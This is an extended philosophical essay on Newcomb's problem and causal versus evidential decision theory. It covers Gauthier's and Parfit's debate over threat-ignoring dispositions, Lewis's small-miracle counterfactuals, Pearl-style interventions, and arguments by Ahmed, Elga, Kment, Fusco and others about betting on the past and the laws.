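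This makes Joe's case different from the robot's. For the robot, it matters a great deal whether we imagine that it two-boxes by accident or because it has a different disposition. If Joe gives in by accident, he loses 10. If he had always been disposed to give in, he would have shined Tom's shoes about a hundred times and lost about 1,000. Either way, he is far better off than dead. To defend his refusal, one has to judge it as if he didn't yet know about the glitch.

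### Gauthier's retreat

Gauthier at first accepted that it was rational to ignore the fatal threat, but Parfit recounts that Gauthier later weakened his view. On the weaker view, it is rational to act on a disposition only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. With the numbers above, Joe has no such reason once Tom threatens him, so he can give in.

Parfit then changed the example so that the disposition had already saved the islander's life, perhaps because he would otherwise have obeyed an order that proved fatal. A rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Acquiring the disposition has still been good for him overall, so Gauthier's weaker rule requires him to refuse and die. Parfit saw no reason why a past benefit should require him to give up his life.

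A still weaker rule would make it rational to act on a disposition only if *having it now* is making one's life go better. Under this rule, the islander can rationally hand over the coconut, but the farmer can also rationally break his promise. Once his neighbour has brought in his crops, being trustworthy does nothing more for him, and he would gain by shedding the disposition for an afternoon if he could. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such promises is rational, so this repair seems to give up too much.

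In a more extreme example, which Parfit named after Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. The linking premise implies that burning them is still rational, because the act results from a state that was well worth being in.

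Parfit considers such acts unwelcome side effects of a useful disposition. Joe's disposition kept Tom away as long as Tom was thinking clearly, but the refusal itself deterred nobody. One can accept these side effects for the sake of the disposition and still call the acts irrational.

One could also deny that Joe decided anything. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a person who binds herself to a plan as turning her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. Schwarz accepts that a rational agent might end up taking one box this way, but denies that she could rationally *decide* to. If the pill worked like that, Joe made his only decision when he swallowed it, and it was a good one. This wouldn't help Gauthier, who wants the farmer to have a good reason at harvest time for helping.

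### An exception for obvious glitches

A commenter on Chappell's post suggested that Joe had chosen the wrong disposition and would have done better to ignore all threats except those that clearly result from an accidental glitch. Tom doesn't choose to have glitches, so giving in to these threats wouldn't encourage more of them.

If Joe could always recognize a real glitch, he would lose almost nothing by making the exception. But if Tom could fake one, he could get his shoes shined again. When p is 0.0005, Joe loses 500 on average by having the disposition without exceptions, and with the exception he would lose 10 each time Tom successfully faked a glitch. So the exception is worth having if Tom can get away with fewer than about 50 fakes, which depends on how good an actor he is and how transparent he is.

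Parfit anticipated this reply. Gauthier had said that any qualification might make a disposition less valuable in advance, so the example can stipulate that only the unqualified disposition would have worked. And if threat-ignorers may make exceptions for disasters, promise-keepers could claim similar exceptions, which would weaken Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Advising Joe to choose the qualified disposition before he takes the pill is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to judge someone who had good reason to choose the unqualified one and then encountered the glitch.

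Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests another way to design an agent who resists threats, which is to change what the agent cares about. A man with enough pride might rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay. Refusing is then the best act by his own standards, and it deters blackmailers without requiring the linking premise. If Joe's pill had made him hate giving in more than he feared death, his refusal would have been rational on the ordinary view, though taking the pill might still have been bad for him.

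### What "ought" applies to

Some of Chappell's critics thought he was asking the wrong question. One of them argued that acts only ever come from dispositions, so only dispositions are of interest. If the robot were going to take both boxes, the instruction to do so would have to be somewhere in its program, where the predictor would have read it. Another commenter set out the argument this seemed to rely on:

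1. It is impossible to have a one-boxing disposition and take both boxes.
2. If a person ought to do something, she can do it.
3. So it is false that someone with a one-boxing disposition ought to take both boxes.

The same commenter then parodied the argument. If John is so averse to losses that he can't maximize expected utility in some situation, then by the same reasoning it is false that he ought to. The argument also works in reverse, since someone with a two-boxing disposition can't take one box, and so it is false that she ought to. Such an argument would excuse anyone from doing anything she was firmly disposed not to do.

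The critic replied that "ought" can be about which act to perform or about which disposition to have. John ought to maximize expected utility in the sense that he ought to have a different disposition. In everyday cases the two uses agree, because nobody rewards or punishes a disposition except through the acts it leads to. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, where the critic held that the use that applies to dispositions gives the right answer, so we might as well adopt it everywhere.

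This avoids the parody but gives up the argument from "ought implies can", since John can't change his disposition at the moment of choice either. The other commenter argued that if an agent can't switch to a better procedure unless its present one tells it to, it seems that it should always use whatever procedure it started with. A defender could answer that "can" doesn't mean "can, given one's present disposition", but then a two-boxer can say the same about acts.

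Parfit had made a similar point about Gauthier. He held that a person could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters, if nothing but her own desires or dispositions stopped her. Unless we read "could" in some such way, determinism would make every act rational, since nobody could ever have acted otherwise. Gauthier seems to agree. In *Assure and Threaten* he holds that being rational doesn't limit which acts are possible for a person; she chooses among them based on her reasons.

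The premise about impossibility also holds only for total dispositions. If the predictor detects only coarse dispositions, which allow for accidents, the argument lacks a premise it needs.

### Fisher's critical point

Justin Fisher tried to repair Gauthier's theory. His *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* identifies problems in Gauthier's formulation, develops a new one, and compares it with CDT. The theory evaluates an agent's dispositions from what Fisher calls the critical point. In Newcomb's problem, this point comes before all the events in the usual story, including the predictor's filling of the box. A one-boxing disposition has better prospects from that point, so the theory counts taking one box as rational. Fisher does not think intuitions about cases can decide between his theory and CDT. He argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion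 of rationality.

The theory's verdict depends on the critical point, the time from which we assess Joe's dispositions. If we choose a time before he took the pill, ignoring threats is best whenever p is below 0.001, and the theory counts his fatal refusal as rational. If we choose the moment just after Tom's slip, giving in is best. Defenders of the theory need a reason for choosing the earlier time that doesn't already assume that Joe should stick to his plan. Greene makes a related choice in his own theory, which he presents as completing Gauthier's project. In that theory, agents should follow the plan that would have maximized expected value at the beginning, even if another act now looks better.

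One objection concerns predictions made before the agent existed. Suppose the predictor examined the whole universe a billion years ago and worked out what the agent would do. If the critical point must fall within the agent's lifetime, that point comes too late to affect the prediction, and the theory recommends taking both boxes, even though one-boxers would still end up richer.

Defenders have replied that the critical point can move further back. The agent had no dispositions at that earlier point, but the physical system that later produced it had tendencies, and we can ask which of those would have been best. For a human being, this means assessing the tendencies of something that wasn't a person. It is less strange for the robot, whose engineers settled on its program before they built it. The theory also gives only informal guidance on locating the critical point, so critics conclude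 that it doesn't yet determine what to do. Defenders answer that such ancient predictions hardly matter in practice, and that an agent with limited time needs to ignore most of the universe.

### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

The argument from one-boxers' greater wealth, known as "Why ain'cha rich?", motivates all these theories. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, presents it as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than people who follow CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't.

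Wells replies with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer puts in the million if the player has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue gets far richer while forgoing $1,000 a month, and Green could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem has the same structure. If the predictor scans each player's brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have, only players with that property get the chance to win a million, so comparing the players' wealth shows what opportunities they had and little about their choices.

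Defenders of two-boxing sometimes also complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene thinks this is false, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever theory leads her to do it. He suggests treating the problem as an experiment and asking what the experimenter varies. If we vary only the act and keep the forecast fixed, taking both boxes always brings in an extra $1,000. If we vary which theory people follow before the predictor examines them, the one-boxers get rich.

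In Bluecomb, adopting another decision theory wouldn't change Green's eyes, but in Greene's second experiment it would change what the predictor finds in a player's brain. The change has to come before the scan, so the player has an excellent reason to have become a one-boxer by then. To conclude that she also has a reason to take one box, the player needs something like the linking premise, which Greene supplies by arguing that decision theories are the right thing to test.

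Even the advantage of being a one-boxer depends on what else might happen. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, where one-boxers from the original problem get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. Suppose a person will face one of the two games, with a perfect predictor in each, and let r be the chance that it is the Revenge. Her expected winnings are:

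- If she would one-box in the original problem: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + r × $1,000
- If she would two-box in it: (1 − r) × $1,000 + r × $1,001,000

The one-boxer has better prospects if r is below about 0.49975. Schwarz sees no reason to think either game is more likely than the other. A commenter on his post disagreed, because people often trust those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems right about ordinary life. But Schwarz replied that people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so fewer everyday situations are structured like Newcomb's problem than the comparison suggests.

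Wells thinks arguments from wealth are sound when everyone has the same opportunities, and he constructs a case of this kind that counts against EDT. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or buy the same box for $3,000. A predictor has forecast whether she will buy it and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if it holds the invoice and the forecast was "buy". In the other two cases, a second coin toss sets the light. The player may look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

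Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, buying the box guarantees that it contains the cheque, for a net gain of $3,000, while taking it for free leaves some chance of the invoice and gains an average of about $2,667. If the light is off, buying the box loses an average of about $3,667, while taking it for free loses $4,000 for certain. So a follower of EDT who looks at the light will buy the box whatever she sees, and she will lose an average of $2,000 a game. Foreseeing this, she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000.

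The predictor doesn't explain this gap, because the contents of the box depend only on a fair coin. But the case doesn't count against Gauthier or Fisher, because someone choosing a disposition in advance would also choose to look at the light and take the box for free, and would make the same $1,000.

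## The counterfactual as a small miracle

Greene's first experiment keeps the forecast fixed and varies only the act. To run it on the robot, we have to imagine a game in which everything is the same up to the choice, but the robot takes both boxes. Causal theorists usually rely on David Lewis's account of the nearest possible world, which explains how to make such a change as small as possible.

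### Lewis's recipe

A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone. On the standard account, "if A had happened, O would have happened" is true if O happens in all the A-worlds closest to ours, where closeness means similarity in the respects that matter. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis ranked those respects:

1. Above all, avoid large and widespread violations of the actual laws of nature.
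2. Next, make the region in which the two worlds match exactly as large as possible.
3. After that, avoid even small and local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to facts that match only approximately.

Suppose that our world is deterministic, so that the laws and the complete state of the world at any one time settle everything else, and that the robot takes one box. It then takes one box in every world with exactly the same past and the same exceptionless laws, so to imagine it taking two we have to change the past or the laws. If we kept the laws, the imagined world would have to differ from ours at every earlier moment, and no part of the past would match exactly. On Lewis's ranking, a world with one small violation of our laws is much closer to ours than that. Kment summarizes the result in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, writing that the closest worlds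 are like ours until shortly before the act, then diverge smoothly by a small "miracle", and conform perfectly to our laws from then on.

In the robot's case, the counterfactual world matches the actual one until a fraction of a second before the robot's arm moves. Then a little charge in one circuit moves in a way the actual laws don't allow, and the command for one box becomes a command for two. After that, everything follows ordinary physics. The predictor filled the opaque box the day before, when the two worlds still matched, so the million is there and two-boxing would have gained the robot $1,000.

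A second miracle could in principle bring the two worlds back together and extend the region of exact match, but it would have to be large and widespread to remove every trace of the first. By then the arm has disturbed the air, light has bounced off it, and the missing box has left a gap on the table. Lewis's ranking gives first priority to avoiding large, widespread miracles.

The result is the same for a predictor who foresees accidents. In this game, no ray was on its way, so the predictor rightly expected one-boxing and filled the opaque box. If a miracle occurs just before the act, the predictor has nothing to detect the day before.

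The blogger jackmastermind, in *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics*, objects that this is contradictory. A deterministic robot with the same past and the same laws can't do anything else, so CDT must be imagining a machine that breaks exceptionless laws. Lewis's nearest world contains no such contradiction. The miracle violates a law of our world, but that regularity has an exception in the nearest world, so it isn't an exceptionless law there. jackmastermind anticipates this answer and replies that a causal theorist can't say the laws would have been different, since choices don't cause laws to change. But on Lewis's account the miracle comes before the act, so the act doesn't cause it. However, a law would have been broken if the robot had taken both boxes, and this becomes a problem when the agent has bet money on the laws.

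### Miracles and chance events

A small miracle differs from a chance disruption, such as a cosmic ray, even if the robot's arm moves in the same way. The past and the laws together rule out the miracle, but they may allow the disruption, however improbable it is.

In a deterministic world, a ray that strikes the robot has been on course to do so for as long as it has existed, and we call the strike a chance event only because nobody knew it was coming. If no ray was coming, creating one would take a larger miracle than flipping the bit directly. So the nearest world in which a deterministic robot takes both boxes probably contains no ray.

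Suppose the world is chancy, and a radioactive atom in the chip's casing had a one-in-a-billion chance of decaying at the critical moment and flipping the bit. The atom didn't decay, but a world in which it did can have exactly the same past and laws as ours. We therefore no longer have to choose between preserving the past and preserving the laws, and the nearest world contains an unlikely event but no miracle. The box is still full, and two-boxing still gains $1,000.

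Because of chance, the act might have led to different results in equally close worlds, in which case there may be no single outcome that *would* have followed. Kment points out that Lewis and James Joyce have versions of CDT that don't require one. We also have to decide what to do about chance events that come after the act. Kment adapts an example from Dorothy Edgington in which someone declines to buy lottery ticket 17, and 17 then wins an indeterministic draw. It seems true that she would have won if she had bought it, so we keep the result of the draw fixed. But if the lottery company had used a different machine, 17 might or might not have won.

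Kment explains the difference by causation. Buying a ticket has no effect on the draw, while the choice of machine is part of the draw's causal history. He concludes that the closest worlds match ours as well as possible in the facts that the decision doesn't causally affect, including later ones. This applies to a variant of Newcomb's problem in which a random device fills the box a minute *after* the choice, using odds that the predictor set the day before. If the device put the million in, it would also have done so if the robot had taken both boxes.

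### Comparing miracles as news

A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* proposed a decision rule based on the small miracle. For each option, the agent imagines that an "unanticipated local miracle" makes her take it, and asks how good that news would be. She then takes the option whose miracle would be the best news.

Like EDT, the rule compares pieces of news, but it gives the same answer as CDT. Since nobody anticipated the miracle, the agent learns nothing about the forecast from it. The opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever act the miracle produces, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

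It matters that both acts come from miracles. An agent who thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty would value miraculous two-boxing at $501,000. She would value *ordinary* one-boxing at $990,000, because it is evidence that the predictor expected one box. If she compared these two values, she would take one box, which is the wrong choice by the causal theorist's standards.

The commenter held that the rule is coherent even though such miracles do not occur, and this seems right. An engineer can work out how a bridge would bear its load with one cable missing, and use the answer to compare two designs, even though nobody is going to remove a cable. Similarly, the rule requires the agent to put a value on each imagined miracle, which she can do without expecting one to happen. However, if the agent gives miracles a probability of exactly zero, she cannot use ordinary conditional probabilities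 and needs a separate method of supposing a miracle, such as Lewis's.

Coherence doesn't show that the rule is correct. The commenter added that rules with other miracles are coherent too, such as one that places the miracle much earlier and lets it change the agent's disposition. According to the commenter, arguments for one decision theory over another affect humans only because we don't cleanly follow any such theory, so we can be moved by considerations such as which rule's followers get rich.

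### Setting the act by intervention

Statisticians and computer scientists have a way to suppose a different act without describing any miracle. As Fusco notes in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023), the computer scientist Judea Pearl treats causal supposition as conditioning on do(A), an operation on a causal model. The model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. For a predictor who reads dispositions, it has two branches:

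- disposition → forecast → contents of the box → winnings
- disposition → act → winnings

To apply do(two-boxing), we delete the arrow from the disposition to the act and set the act to "both boxes". The other arrows stay, and anything that isn't an effect of the act keeps the probability it had. In the earlier population, half the players are disposed to one-box and one game in a hundred has a disruption. The probability that the box is full is 0.01 if we *observe* a player taking both boxes, but 0.5, the same as for players in general, if we *make* a player take both. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If we know that the player is our robot, we first set the disposition to "one-boxer". The box is then certainly full, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, just as with the miracle.

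An intervention is less specific than a miracle. It replaces whatever normally produces the act without specifying what moved the arm, so the modeller doesn't need to find a place in the circuit where the laws fail. This works because the graph contains only the variables the modeller chose, and these don't usually include the laws of physics. If the winnings depend on the laws, the modeller has to add both the laws and the complete past as variables. In a deterministic world, these two variables together determine the act, so intervening on the act can give the graph a combination of values that no possible world has.

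### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed has used this difficulty to argue against CDT. In one of his cases, as Kment presents it, a woman decides whether to raise her arm, and each option counts as a bet on a proposition P. P is true if the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, determined that she would *not* raise it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
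| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

She is certain that determinism is true and that she has no influence over the past or the laws. If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. So it seems obvious that she should keep her arm down.

On the small-miracle reading, P doesn't depend on what she does, since a miracle today would change neither the state of the universe yesterday nor the laws of the actual world. Let p be her probability for P:

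- Raising: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = $11p − $1
- Keeping it down: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = $11p − $10

Raising her arm comes out $9 better for every value of p, so CDT recommends an act that she knows will lose her a dollar. The problem is the top left cell of the table. It represents a world where yesterday's events and the actual laws determined that her arm would stay down, but she raises it anyway and wins $10. The calculation gives weight to this outcome even though she is certain that it won't happen.

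In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz is inclined to think, contrary to Ahmed's intuition, that raising the arm is the better choice, and doesn't regard the case as a serious challenge to CDT. A two-boxer can defend this position because she already accepts that a person should take both boxes while expecting to find the opaque one empty. The money was never within her control, and neither was P. Schwarz finds Ahmed's other case much harder to answer.

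### A bet on the laws

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe this case as follows. A scientist has excellent evidence for L, a system of deterministic laws. She has to finish her paper by either endorsing L or denying it, and she cares only about telling the truth. With the small miracle, however, denying L never does worse than endorsing it:

- Suppose that L is true and she endorses it, so she is right. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same. But L and that past together entail that she endorses L, so L would have been false, and her denial would also have been right.
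- Suppose that she denies L, and that endorsing it would have been right. Then L holds in the nearest world in which she endorses it, and that world has the same past as ours. If L were true in our world too, she would be endorsing it here. She isn't, so L is false and her denial is right.

A numerical example shows how bad this is. Suppose she is 99% confident in L, thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny it whether or not it is true, and knows that if L is false, it would be false whatever she wrote. Endorsing L would be right only if L is true and she is going to endorse it (probability 0.495). Denying L would be right in that same case and also whenever L is false (probability 0.505 in total). So she should deny a theory she is 99% sure of.

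Williamson and Sandgren call the laws "modally fragile" on Lewis's account, because they break whenever we suppose that someone acts differently. This fragility matters here because the scientist's prize depends on the laws that the miracle breaks. In Newcomb's problem, the prize is a box of money, which a miracle in the robot's circuits doesn't affect.

### Elga's dilemma

A causal theorist who tries to fix this by choosing a better counterfactual will not find one that does everything she wants, as Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Let D be a deterministic theory to which the agent gives a probability above one half. Let H be the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that the agent raises her hand now. In Elga's first problem, raising her hand counts as endorsing D and keeping it down counts as denying D. The second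 is a Newcomb problem in which H's being true corresponds to the million being in the box. M is a large prize and T a small one.

| | Laws: D true | Laws: D false | Newcomb: H true | Newcomb: H false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | 1 | 0 | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | 0 | 1 | M + T | T |

It seems that she should raise her hand in the problem about the laws. In the Newcomb problem, keeping it down is better by T whether or not H is true, so a two-boxer should keep it down. Elga's proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it, which includes EDT and nearly all versions of CDT. Write the probabilities under each supposition like this:

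| Supposition | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| She keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that she raises her hand, and D without H entails that she doesn't. The theory favours endorsing D only if a is greater than d + f, and so greater than d. In the Newcomb problem, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Keeping it down is worth more for every T, however small compared with M, only if a + b is no greater than d, which means that a is no greater than d either. No set of probabilities meets both conditions.

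The small-miracle reading satisfies the condition for two-boxing because it keeps the past fixed, which makes H equally likely under both suppositions. As a result, it must fail the bet on the laws. Dorr (2016) argues instead for keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary. The past might differ only in a slightly different arrangement of atoms, so presumably the robot would still find its million. This handles the bet on the laws, but Williamson and Sandgren reply with the case of a scientist who is convinced of determinism and almost sure that the universe was once in some exact state. On Dorr's account, she would do no worse by denying that it was ever in that state.

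Elga, a causal theorist, doesn't choose between the possible responses, which include holding that our choices influence the laws, giving up two-boxing in the special Newcomb problem, and using different suppositions in different problems. The last response needs a rule for deciding which supposition applies, and it is hard to see what the rule would be for a choice that combines both bets.

### Denying that there is a choice

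Perhaps an agent who believes in determinism has nothing to decide. Pruss (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*, argues that if an agent is sure of determinism, at least one of her two options has no defined value, so she can't consistently deliberate. Joyce has defended the milder view that the agent isn't really facing a choice if the deterministic theory is true, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that it is false.

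Kment tests this with a bet on determinism. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it pays $1 if determinism is false and loses $1,000,000 if it is true. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that determinism is true. If she ignores the possibility that it is true because it would leave her without a real choice, she will bet against it to win a dollar. This is hard to accept as good advice.

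### Keeping both the past and the laws

Williamson and Sandgren would rather make the laws as robust as the past. Their bolder proposal, which builds on work by Daniel Nolan, uses *impossible worlds*. The nearest world in which the scientist denies L has the same past and laws as ours, even though they determine that she won't deny it. L is still true there, so her denial is wrong, and CDT gives the right advice. Williamson and Sandgren deliberately accept the contradictory world that jackmastermind accused causal theorists of imagining.

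The drawback is that an impossible world doesn't obey ordinary logic. A contradiction normally entails everything, so Williamson and Sandgren need a further rule to keep the impossibility small and local. The agent also has to put a value on inconsistent outcomes. Schwarz had suggested a similar approach in *Decision-making under determinism* but, they report, was uncomfortable with this part of it.

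For readers who distrust impossible worlds, Williamson and Sandgren also propose interpreting L as a claim about *this* world in particular. If the scientist had acted differently, a miracle would have broken L in the world where she did so, but it would still be true that L holds in our world, so a denial of that claim would have been false. This avoids contradictions, but a critic can stipulate that the bet concerns whichever world the scientist would have been in. Williamson and Sandgren then have to say that such a bet isn't a coherent decision problem.

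Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, starts from the same complaint, that standard theories must deny either that the laws would have held or that the past would have been the same, and that either denial causes trouble for CDT. He wants an account on which both are true. Under determinism, no possible world combines the same past and laws with a different act, so anyone who holds such an account must either accept impossible worlds or give up the idea that all the things that would have been true could have been true together.

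### Ignoring unlawful outcomes

Making the laws robust doesn't solve the bet on the past. It even helps create new cases, such as Williamson and Sandgren's Betting on Betting. A bet loses $10 if the agent actually takes it and pays $100 if she actually doesn't. Declining it costs nothing. Suppose a robot has read its own program and is 99% sure that it won't bet. Standard CDT holds fixed whether the robot actually bets, so it values the bet at 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $10 = $98.90. But the robot can't take the bet without losing $10.

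In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) handle such cases with a modification called Selective CDT. The agent excludes any outcome she knows would require a violation of the actual laws, then scales up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they sum to one. In Ahmed's bet on the past, the agent can then only lose $1 by raising her arm and only win $1 by keeping it down. The robot declines its bet because the bet is worth −$10.

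Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the modified theory still recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. There is certainly a risk that it doesn't when an agent knows that the past and the laws guarantee a correct forecast. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then break a law, as would taking one box and finding it empty. Once she excludes those outcomes, she is comparing $1,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one.

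Kment objects that the filter misses some bad bets. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails, and the agent hasn't seen how it landed. If she raises her arm, she wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. As before, P is true only if she keeps her arm down, so raising it wins 40% of the time and keeping it down wins 60%. But each act is lawfully compatible with both winning and losing, so Selective CDT filters out neither outcome for either act. It values raising her arm at 0.4 + 0.6p dollars and keeping it down at 0.6p, and so recommends raising it, which is the worse bet.

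### Credences that move during deliberation

Fusco questions Elga's proof rather than the theory of counterfactuals. The proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both of the answers a causal theorist wants. But an agent learns about herself while deciding. As she becomes more confident that she will raise her hand, she becomes more confident that the laws predicted it. So she may start both problems with the same probabilities but have different probabilities in each by the time she acts.

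Fusco imagines a woman in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. If she is 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But if she takes the bus, she grows more confident on the way that the money is in Secaucus, and by the time she arrives she is sure she chose well. Fusco's version of CDT permits either choice, because each looks best once she is confident of making it.

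If the agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, she can't end up with two sets of probabilities. Fusco answers that she faces one new problem, with the prizes added together. Unless the small prize T is larger than the prize for being right about D, keeping her hand down no longer wins in every case, so a causal theorist has no prior commitment about what she should do.

Fusco's reply exposes a gap between Elga's theorem and the conclusion that CDT gives inconsistent advice, but it doesn't successfully defend the small-miracle account. The argument about the scientist showed that, whatever her probabilities, whenever endorsing L would be right, denying it would be right too. This includes the probabilities she reaches at the end of her deliberation. So Fusco's reply seems to need a different account of what would happen if the scientist acted differently, and Fusco deliberately avoids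 committing herself to one.

### Only possible acts count

Kment gives up more of CDT than the others do. In his theory, the agent evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. If she is certain that the world is chancy in the relevant way, all her options pass this test and she should follow CDT. If she is certain of determinism, only the act she will actually perform passes, so assuming that an act is possible amounts to assuming that she performs it. She should then follow EDT. In between, the value of an act is a weighted average:

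U(A) = w × (value according to EDT) + (1 − w) × (value according to CDT)

Here w is the probability of determinism, given that A is possible. The theory gives the intuitive answers about both of Ahmed's bets. But it also recommends one-boxing to anyone who is certain of determinism, which most causal theorists will find unacceptable.

The verdict can also change abruptly. Suppose an agent thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she is certain that the past gives one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 but doesn't guarantee it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that the past guarantees her act, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that this jump is less surprising than it looks, because in a chancy world she learns nothing about the box by learning that an act is possible,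 while in a deterministic world she learns a great deal.

For agents who are unsure about determinism, the recommendation also depends on how sure they are of what they will choose. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two should take one if her probability for determinism is above about 0.002. The robot, however, expects to take one box in all but one game in a billion. Assuming two-boxing is possible for it, determinism is extremely unlikely, because two-boxing would almost certainly be impossible in a deterministic world. So w is close to zero for two-boxing, and the theory recommends that the robot take both boxes unless it is certain of determinism to within about one part in a million.

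## The counterfactual as a different disposition

A small miracle changes what the agent does and leaves her character alone. We can also suppose that she had been a different sort of person all along. Pruss shows how much this matters with a player named Tamara, who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She can wonder about one-boxing in two ways:

- What if Tamara had been disposed to take one box in games like this?
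- What if Tamara had taken one box in this game?

If she had been disposed to take one box, the predictor would have filled it and she would have won $1,000,000. If she had merely taken one box this time, with the forecast unchanged, she would have won nothing, $1,000 less than she got. The robot is disposed to take one box, so it would have won less if it had been disposed to take both, but more if it had merely taken both this time, with the forecast unchanged.

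Pruss concludes that we should ask separately which disposition Tamara should have and what she should do. But this assumes that the forecast would have been the same if she had taken one box. Someone who knows her well might disagree, because Tamara is a confirmed two-boxer and would have taken one box only if she had been a different sort of player. In that case, she would have got the million whether we suppose that she had a one-boxer's disposition or just that she took one box.

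### Proud Jim and angry Jack

This kind of reasoning, from a different present to a different past, is called backtracking. Lewis illustrates it with a borrowed story in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

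Lewis thinks either conclusion can be right, though not both together, because counterfactuals are vague and context settles what we hold fixed. Normally we hold the past fixed, so we imagine that Jim somehow overcomes his pride, asks, and is refused. When someone offers a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners switch to a reading that makes its conclusion true, and they switch back when the conversation moves on. The phrase "would have to have been" is a common sign of the switch.

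On a backtracking reading, if the robot took both boxes, its engineers would have to have built it differently, so the opaque box would have been empty. Lewis set such readings aside because he wanted to explain why the future depends on the present and the past normally doesn't. His reason leaves open whether an agent may use them when choosing.

### Horgan's defence of one-boxing

In 1981 Terence Horgan accepted Lewis's view that context decides whether a counterfactual backtracks, and argued that Newcomb's problem calls for backtracking. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, quote his proposal about which worlds are closest. He compares two worlds in which a one-boxer takes both boxes instead. In the first she finds the million, and the world matches ours perfectly until the moment of choice, but the predictor is wrong. In the second she finds the opaque box empty,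 and the predictor is right, but the world has differed from ours since before the forecast. Horgan gives the predictor's correctness more weight than the match with the past, so he ranks the second world as closer.

Viger and colleagues also take a dilemma from Horgan. Suppose a miracle turns a one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant. If the forecast stays the same, the predictor is wrong, which they say contradicts her stipulated success rate. If the forecast changes too, the box is empty. The first half of the dilemma is weak because a predictor who is right 99% of the time is still wrong in one game in a hundred, and a mistake in a game that nobody actually plays doesn't lower her success rate.

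In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* (2013), Dorst argues more carefully that a player can't be confident that the forecast will match her choice unless she thinks it would match in nearly all the ways the game might easily have gone. Suppose, for simplicity, that it matches in every nearby world. Then the million is there in the nearest world where she takes one box, but not in the nearest world where she takes both. Under Gibbard and Harper's own CDT formula, one-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Dorst infers that causal theorists must either accept a theory much closer to EDT or stop defining theirs with counterfactuals, but not that players should take one box.

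He also gives an example in which the past depends on the present without the present causing it. Suppose today is a person's only chance to visit the zoo. Whether she was one year away from a visit a year ago depends on whether she goes today. But being "one year away from a visit" is a fact about today described from last year's standpoint, and a box's being full of money isn't that kind of fact. A causal theorist can also say that a predictor may be right in nearly all nearby worlds and still be wrong in the nearest one. For the robot, that might be a world where a single charge in a circuit strays.

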